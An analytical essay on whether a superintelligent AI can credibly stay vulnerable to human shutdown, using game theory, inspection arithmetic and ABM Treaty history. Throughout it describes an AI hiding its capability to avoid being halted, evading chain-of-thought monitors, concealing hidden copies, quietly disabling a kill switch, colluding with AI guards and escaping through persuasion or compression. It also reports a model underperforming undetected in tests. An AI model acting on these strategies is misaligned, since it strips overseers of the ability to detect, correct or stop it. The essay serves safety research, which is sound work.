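In Mohseni's model, an AI may or may not be highly capable, and may or may not be aligned, meaning that it cares about people. Humans test its capability and then decide whether to halt it. A capable AI can pretend to be weak, but this lowers its payoff, and the test sometimes detects the pretense. Humans cannot observe alignment, and they would halt an AI they knew was highly capable because they would expect to be worse off on average if they let it continue.

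Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans gain 10 from continuing with a weak AI and 50 from continuing with a capable, aligned one, but lose 100 if the AI is capable and misaligned. If half of capable AIs are misaligned, humans lose 25 on average by continuing with a capable AI, so they halt every AI that appears capable. Suppose also that continuing is worth 10 to the AI and that the test catches 20 percent of capable AIs that pretend to be weak. Pretending is then worth 8 to a capable AI, minus whatever it gives up by pretending, while honesty is worth nothing because humans would halt it.

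Every capable AI therefore pretends to be weak if pretending lowers its payoff by less than 8. Aligned AIs have the same reason to pretend as misaligned ones, and a further reason if they expect to do people good. Humans who caught an AI pretending would learn that it was capable, but nothing about whether it was aligned.

In this example, humans will let apparently weak AIs continue if no more than a third of AIs are capable. If a fifth are capable, humans' average payoff is 8 when AIs take the tests honestly and 4 when capable AIs conceal their ability. Better tests would stop the concealment only if they were very good. If pretending lowered the AI's payoff by 1, the test would have to catch it more than 90 percent of the time.

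Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. In the example, if humans could screen AIs so that less than a third of the capable ones were misaligned, humans would gain on average by letting capable AIs continue. Capable AIs would then have no reason to hide their capability. But humans would need a reliable test of alignment, and an AI might be able to fool that test too.

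Some evidence suggests that current models could hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra deliberately underperformed without detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows that Astra can do so when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Searching for hidden hardware

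If the AI's behaviour may be misleading, humans can look for the machines it would need to run a hidden copy of itself. Suppose inspectors visit a random fifth of all possible sites on ten occasions. Each time, they have an 80 percent chance of missing a copy that stays in one place, so the chance of missing it every time is about 11 percent. If they initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that such a copy existed, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 10 percent.

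These figures hold only if the list of sites is complete and inspectors recognise the copy when they find it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the copy is at an unlisted site, the chance of missing it rises to about 20 percent, and no number of further visits can bring it below 10 percent. If inspectors overlook the copy half the time when they visit the right building, they have a 35 percent chance of missing it in all ten rounds.

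Moving the copy at random would not help the AI, since the inspectors would still have a one in five chance of visiting the right site each time. But if the AI could read their plans, it could always keep the copy away from the site they were about to visit. The 11 percent figure would not hold in that case, or if the AI could deceive the inspectors every time. The inspectors could reduce the risk of the AI learning their plans by rolling dice to choose the site on the morning of each visit.

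An AI that hides five fixed copies at different sites has about a 43 percent chance that at least one survives the ten rounds, compared with 11 percent for a single copy. But the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one of the five, which would expose the AI. An AI that only wanted to survive might accept this, while one that needed human trust would probably do better to hide a single copy or none.

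Humans could also track chips from the factory onwards. If factories had made a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 990,000, the missing 10,000 might be broken, lost or in a secret data centre. This works best while only a few factories, all run by humans, can make such chips. It fails if the AI can build its own factory or get enough computing power from ordinary devices.

Chips might eventually do some of the checking. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that could stop an AI from having certain dangerous abilities, but it may take several more years to develop. A superintelligence might find a way around the hardware, particularly if it had helped design it.

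### Letting humans study a copy

Inspecting buildings reveals little about what the AI intends. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton considers how advanced AIs might reassure each other about their intentions. One AI could let another examine a copy of it until the other understood what commitments the first had made. An AI could also give humans a copy of itself. They could run the copy in isolation, study its internal workings, and see what it did when given a chance to disable an off switch.

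An AI might have a good reason to refuse to let humans inspect a copy of it, because the copy might reveal secrets that rivals could use or a weakness through which someone could destroy the AI. For two AIs, Clifton proposes that each make a copy of itself, and that the copies inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach an agreement. Between humans and an AI, a trusted group of inspectors could study the copy in a sealed building and announce only whether the switch would work. People outside would depend on the inspectors' honesty and competence.

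If AIs with a working off switch could easily prove it, humans would become suspicious of any AI that didn't, which could pressure every AI to offer proof. Clifton notes that this pressure can fail when disclosure is harmful, and suggests revealing information only after the other side has committed to an agreement. For example, an AI might reveal where its chips are once humans had bound themselves not to attack them unless the AI broke the agreement. But humans may have no way to make such a promise binding.

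Clifton also thinks inspection has limits. Early AIs may be opaque to one another and not yet able to design more transparent successors. Later ones may be so complex that the only way to learn what they would do is to simulate them in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. It may also be hard to verify that an AI's disclosures are genuine.

These limits would be worse for human inspectors, who would understand much less of what they saw. Humans could check that the copy matched the files on the AI's declared machines by comparing digital fingerprints, but they could not check undeclared machines this way. Even a genuine copy might realise it was being inspected and change its behaviour. A copy of a superintelligence could also be dangerous, because it might persuade the inspectors to let it out.

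### What current models reveal in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers read it, often with the help of another AI, to catch bad behaviour early. If a superintelligence wrote down its real reasons, reading them would be a good way to check for a hidden defence. But OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

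In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied what causes such changes at OpenAI. They measured how much models could work out without writing anything down, and how well models could control what they wrote. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the writing. They conclude, from imperfect measures, that models will become harder to monitor by reading what they write as they become more intelligent.

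The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, similarly finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It adds that developers still cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

Written reasoning can even mislead the monitor. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full written reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of records compared or explain why the monitor did worse. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications, or the two models may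 overlook the same problems because they are closely related. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

All of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and researchers may yet find better methods for studying a model's internal workings. But humans would probably need other AIs to help them examine a superintelligence, and those AIs could be misled too. Using AIs from different developers would help, as would requiring them to point to physical evidence that people could check themselves.

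### Means that humans designed earlier

Humans will find it easier to trust a switch if they designed and built it before any AI was clever enough to tamper with it. Engineers could keep the design simple enough to trace every wire and store the drawings on paper. They could also seal some switches in storage and later compare them with the ones in use. If these checks found nothing wrong, humans would have good evidence that no AI had planted a hidden flaw in the switch.

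But human designers also make mistakes, and a superintelligence might find a flaw they missed. It might also bypass the switch without tampering with it, for instance by misleading the guards or moving its work elsewhere. An old switch is no evidence that the AI lacks a hidden copy of itself, and a switch that passes inspection could still be changed later.

Early designs also have to last. Parts wear out, and if the AI designs or makes the replacements, humans lose the advantage of having built the original. They could stockpile spare parts and keep a small factory that uses only old methods. But these measures would not help if the AI moved to a new kind of computer that the off switch did not fit. Humans would then have to either forbid hardware they could not check, and lose its benefits, or take the AI's word that the new machines were just as easy to turn off.

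## Whether the vulnerability could be secretly undone

Even if inspectors test an AI's off switch, count its chips and find everything as the AI promised, they learn only how things stood on the day of the inspection. The AI could disable the switch a week later, or leave it alone and grow until nothing humans controlled mattered to it.

### How a real vulnerability can end

| How it ends | Example | Does the AI break its promise? | What humans might notice |
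|---|---|---|---|
| The means stops working | The AI alters the receiver that picks up the kill signal | Yes | A failed drill, or nothing |
| The AI outgrows the penalty | Its chips elsewhere multiply while the number at human sites stays the same | Only if it promised to keep a fixed share at risk | Growth, if the AI reports it honestly |
| The holders change their minds or leave | New officials see no need for the switch | Not necessarily | Ordinary votes and appointments |
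| People depend on the AI too much to stop it | Hospitals can't run for a day without it | No | Excuses for postponing drills |
| A later system falls outside the agreement | The AI designs a successor with no switch | That depends on the wording | A new system, if it runs in the open |

Disabling the switch plainly undoes the vulnerability. The other changes can happen without anybody intending them, although an AI that wanted to be free could encourage them. If it gave hospitals better software at no charge, it would help patients but also make its own shutdown more harmful. Humans could not tell from the offer which effect the AI intended, or whether it intended both.

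The holders of the switch can change through ordinary retirement, without bribery or blackmail. Suppose five officials control the switch and one retires every two years. After six years, most of the holders will have had no part in the original agreement. If they have only seen the AI behave well, they may consider the switch outdated and not worth the expense. An AI that expects this gives up little by accepting vulnerability now, so its acceptance is weak evidence of goodwill.

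### Leaving openly

A party can also end its vulnerability in public. The ABM Treaty let a country withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* points out that the treaty had no procedure for reviewing this decision, so each country could apparently judge for itself. The departing country did have to state what the events were.

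The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in 2001 in notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* records. Within days of the treaty's end in 2002, officials broke ground on interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, where preparatory work had begun the year before. According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty would have allowed the site if it were strictly for testing. A party can therefore use permitted work to shorten the time it needs to build defenses after it leaves. Russia still had more than six months' warning, because the silos had yet to be built.

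A notice period would help humans only if the AI could not finish protecting itself within it and humans could do something useful in the meantime. Patell and Guest consider a similar interval for the United States, in which rivals could negotiate a new international order or advance their own AI. Humans could not catch up with a superintelligence in six months, but they could move hospitals and power grids onto other systems and halt the AI while they still had the means.

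An AI that foresaw this would hesitate to give notice. Suppose humans would halt it after 90 percent of open notices but would catch only 60 percent of secret reversals. An AI that wanted to be free would then have a 10 percent chance of succeeding openly and a 40 percent chance in secret. Humans could remove the incentive for secrecy by promising not to halt an AI that gave notice, but a superintelligence could then free itself just by giving notice.

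A party can also leave an agreement without admitting it. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty that exempted technologies unlike those of 1972 from the ban on testing space-based and mobile defences. Congress objected strongly, and the administration never acted on the new interpretation. An AI that had promised not to disable its kill switch might describe installing a filter on the kill signal as routine maintenance. Before the filter was in place, humans would have to settle whether it broke the promise.

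### Breakout time and response time

Humans can answer a secret reversal only if they finish responding before the AI finishes protecting itself. In other words,

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the AI needs 30 days to undo its vulnerability, and humans need 10 days to detect the reversal, 5 to decide what to do and 2 to do it. They would have responded by day 17, 13 days before the AI was safe from them. If the AI needed only 3 days, it would be safe two weeks before they were ready. Better surveillance alone would not fix this, because humans would still need 7 days to respond even if they detected the reversal immediately.

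Even the 30-day case is less secure than it looks if 10 days is only an average. Suppose humans have a 10 percent chance each day of noticing the reversal. They have to notice by day 23 to leave time for the other steps, which they have about a 91 percent chance of doing. If the breakout time were 14 days, they would have to notice within a week, and the chance would be about 52 percent.

The AI could also do much of the work before anyone had reason to object, as the United States did at Fort Greely. If the first 20 of the 30 days' work looked like ordinary maintenance, humans would have only 10 days from the first suspicious step, instead of the 17 they need.

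Humans could decide faster, but they would then have less time to check whether an alarm was genuine. Warning systems for nuclear attack have an extreme form of this problem. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that a country planning to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive has so little time that its procedures have to be almost automatic. There may be no time to recognise a false alarm. An AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because humans could pause it first and investigate afterwards. This works only if a pause does little harm and the AI can't use the investigation to talk them into lifting it.

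### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty's best-known violation shows how long a response can take even when the evidence is, as the Soviet foreign minister later put it, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid". According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved a plan in September 1979 for new early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Contrary to the treaty's rule on such radars, it was to stand hundreds of miles inside the border and face northeast across Soviet territory, where the warning network had a gap.

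Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, who say that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the radar's inland site mainly to save money. Building at a legal site such as Norilsk would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The official claim that the radar was for tracking spacecraft was partly true.

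American intelligence discovered the building in mid-1983, almost four years after the plan was approved, and the United States quickly called it a violation. The Soviet Union denied this and proposed several bargains. In 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States gave up its own disputed radars in Greenland and Britain. It let a group from the US Congress inspect the site in September 1987, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction the next month. In November six senior officials, among them Lev Zaikov and Eduard Shevardnadze, drafted an internal memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested offering, as a last resort, to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the treaty for ten years.

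The United States wanted the Soviet radar completely dismantled. After a review of the treaty in August 1988, American officials insisted in the *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. They threatened to declare a material breach, which could have justified ending the treaty. But five years after discovering the radar, they had not decided how to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon-led study of the options would not be ready until November.

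In September 1989 Foreign Minister Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station and implied that the military had misled them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) dates the start of demolition to about May 1990, nearly seven years after the discovery.

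The United States could tolerate this delay partly because the radar was slow to build, but the margin was smaller than it may seem. Two radars of the same family, which the Soviet government ordered in 1975, began operating in 1984 and 1985. At that pace, the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been ready in 1988 or 1989, around the time the Soviet Union agreed to take it down. It never operated. Podvig attributes the suspension of work to the American challenge, so protest had an effect long before Washington decided on a response.

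More importantly, a single radar could not defend the country. The Soviet Union would have needed thousands of interceptors and many other radars to guide them. In 1988 the American missile-defence organisation estimated that the Soviet Union could not build such a system before 2000, even if it left the treaty at once. The United States already had decoys and other devices to get its missiles through. American officials still had reason to object, because the radar belonged to a network that might have supported a wider defence, but they could safely argue about it for years. By contrast, OpenAI did not find that its own agents were responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face until days after it happened.

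If Shevardnadze was right about the military, part of the Soviet government broke the treaty while the rest denied it in good faith. Something similar could happen with an AI that runs as many copies. One copy might begin a reversal without telling the others, and humans who questioned the others would get honest answers that didn't reveal it.

### Keeping the physical steps slow

Large radars later became faster to build. By 2013 Russia was assembling its early-warning radars on site from factory-made modules, which a spokesman said had cut construction time from five to nine years to 12 to 18 months (The Moscow Times, 2013). Human engineers achieved this with ordinary methods. A fivefold speedup would cut the 30 days in the earlier example to 6, far less than the 17 that humans need to respond.

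A superintelligence should be able to work faster than Russian engineers, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and trucks to arrive. It is hard to say whether those delays would add up to hours or weeks, and the AI might avoid them altogether. For example, instead of spending years building a chip factory, it could secretly gain control of an existing one. An arrangement that relies on slow construction therefore rests on a real physical limit only if the AI cannot get what it needs without building it.

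### Several means, renewed often

Humans can lengthen the breakout time by keeping several means of stopping the AI, each sufficient by itself. If the AI needs 3 days to defeat one and 30 to defeat another, it remains vulnerable for at least 30 days. Having to defeat more of them also makes the AI more likely to be noticed. If humans have a 40 percent chance of noticing each of three independent attempts in time, they have a 78 percent chance of noticing at least one.

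These benefits disappear if one lie can defeat every means, as one could defeat both the guards and the dead-man switch. Greater intelligence helps find such a shared weakness, though it does not by itself turn three tasks into one.

Another remedy is to make the arrangement expire unless both sides renew it. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, which was frequent enough for defenses that had to be built from concrete and steel. In the 30-day example, humans need 7 days to decide and act, so thorough inspections would have to be no more than 23 days apart. If the AI needed only 3 days to undo its vulnerability, even daily inspections would come too late, because humans would still need 7 days to respond.

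Renewal is more effective against gradual change. At each renewal, humans can check whether the hostage is still worth enough to the AI and demand a larger one if it isn't. Patell and Guest similarly think diplomacy can provide continuing evidence that a government's aims have not shifted. But the right to refuse renewal is of little use once refusing would cause unbearable harm. If the harm from stopping the AI for a day doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times greater after ten years.

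Humans could limit their dependence by going without the AI for one day each month. Hospitals would have to keep other systems running, and officials would stay used to ordering the AI switched off. This safeguard is a human habit, so a clever AI would have no technical barrier to break. But the AI could argue against the practice by truthfully reporting each month how many patients it had harmed.

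### Guarantees that later systems inherit

A switch on current AI systems does little good if their successors lack one. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem and discuss it in relation to foreclosure guarantees, which are meant to make a harmful action impossible. A guarantee could cover an AI's capabilities, so that it cannot help with an attack, or its propensities, so that it refuses to help even when its operator asks. The capabilities needed to help with an attack might emerge as a by-product of general progress, and developers would then have to find and remove them.

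For deliberate vulnerability, the guarantee would be that an AI cannot or will not disable the means of stopping it. The AI would also refuse to help build any system that lacked the same guarantee, and each successor would do the same.

The risk of failure would accumulate along this chain. If each system had a 99 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 generations. Humans might take a century to build 50 generations of AI, but a superintelligence that redesigned itself every week would get through them in a year. Patell and Guest note that nobody can yet make even one AI system reliably refuse certain requests. Anyone with access to a system's parameters can also cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse, and a superintelligence might well have access to its own. Humans would therefore have to know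 that the system had not been altered since they last examined it.

A guarantee that did last could also be dangerous. Researchers want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee designed to resist change would make that harder. Patell and Guest also warn that someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. If some people kept the power to amend the guarantee, the AI could try to persuade them to change it.

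This remedy does not obviously fail as AI becomes more intelligent. An AI that wanted to stay vulnerable would use any extra intelligence to do so, and might design better guarantees than humans could. But an AI that merely obeyed a rule would be more likely to find a gap in it. If it were forbidden to build a system without a switch, for example, it could publish the design and let somebody else build it. The remedy therefore depends on what the AI wants, which humans were unable to establish in the first place.

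Patell and Guest mention a more modest restraint, the expense of building a second set of systems outside an agreement. This could matter a good deal to a government that has to replace its weapons, but it would matter much less to an AI whose successor was mostly software and could run on the same chips.

### Other AIs as guards

If a reversal takes three days, humans may need guards that think as fast as the AI does. Human inspectors can examine only a small part of what it does. If they check one action in a hundred at random and a reversal takes ten actions, there is about a 90 percent chance that they check none of the ten. AI guards might be able to check every action, notice a problem within an hour and pause the system while people decide what to do.

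A superintelligence could come up with a plan that no human would have thought of or, worse, one that humans would not recognise as a plan even while watching it. Weaker AIs could help humans detect such plans up to a point, since checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. But it may take another superintelligence to recognise the danger in the second kind of plan.

Guards able to stop a superintelligence could presumably overpower people if they joined forces with it. They could approve its actions, report that the switch worked and leave known weaknesses unrepaired. Humans would therefore have to trust the guards not to collude, with little more evidence about them than about the AI.

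The danger is smaller if the guards decide independently. Suppose there are five, any one of them can raise the alarm, and each has a 10 percent chance of joining a conspiracy. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five join is one in 100,000. If they are copies of one system, they will probably all decide alike, and the chance is close to one in ten. For guards from different developers, the chance would be somewhere in between, because developers train their systems on much of the same text by similar methods.

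American nuclear weapons have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. Patell and Guest observe that these locks restrain individuals but not the military as a whole. Guards copied from the AI they watch would be limited in the same way: they might stop one faulty copy, but if the AI as a whole decided to end its vulnerability, the guards would be part of that decision.

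Humans could reward guards for exposing a conspiracy, perhaps with computing power to use as they wish. The conspirators could offer a guard a share of everything humans have, but the guard would have to trust them to keep their promise. Here the commitment problem helps humans, though perhaps not for long. The FairBot programs, which cooperate after reading each other's code, suggest that AIs could learn to make binding agreements that humans could neither join nor detect. Using AIs as guards therefore depends on disagreement and mistrust among them, which greater intelligence might help them overcome.

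### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

The best case for lasting limits is that intelligence helps a player choose among possible moves but does not make impossible moves possible. In chess, a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king, however well the other side plays. Some safeguards might put an AI in a similar position. If people choose a 128-bit code by tossing coins, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the tosses can't guess the code any better than a person can, and each guess has about one chance in 340 billion billion billion billion of being right.

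A slow cable is another example. Suppose an AI takes up one terabyte and its building has a single connection to the outside that carries 1,000 bits a second. Sending out a complete copy would take about 250 years, and the AI couldn't use persuasion to increase the cable's capacity. Humans only need some step that takes the AI longer than their own 17 days. It would be surprising if no such step existed, given that computing takes energy, factories take materials and nothing travels faster than light.

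The objection to relying on such limits is that each one applies to a particular route, and the AI needs only one route that humans have missed. It could compress itself to a thousandth of its size and get out in about three months, or send a much smaller program that would build a successor. The slow cable could also carry more than a dozen books' worth of text a day, which might be enough to persuade somebody to walk out with a drive. An AI that can't guess the code might instead trick the person who tossed the coins, or tamper with the device that checks the code.

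Chess players can be certain that a lone king cannot give checkmate because they know all the rules. Humans do not know everything that is physically possible, and experience is a poor guide to how fast something could be done. Soviet engineers took nine years to build a radar, but that does not show that it could not have been built faster. Tests on weaker AIs likewise cannot show how fast a superintelligence could work, and a superintelligence with a faster method would have reason to hide it. Humans could ask it, or another AI, to search for ways to undo the vulnerability that they had overlooked, but they could not tell whether the resulting list was complete.

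This second case seems stronger for an AI that already works throughout the economy. Humans can sometimes prove that one step must be slow, but to set a minimum breakout time they have to show that every route to breakout includes such a step. That is most plausible for an AI that has always been confined to one building with one slow cable, but such an AI would also be much less useful. If a superintelligence voluntarily moved into such a building after years of running hospitals and factories, the cable would limit only what was inside, and humans would have to take the AI's word that it had left nothing outside.
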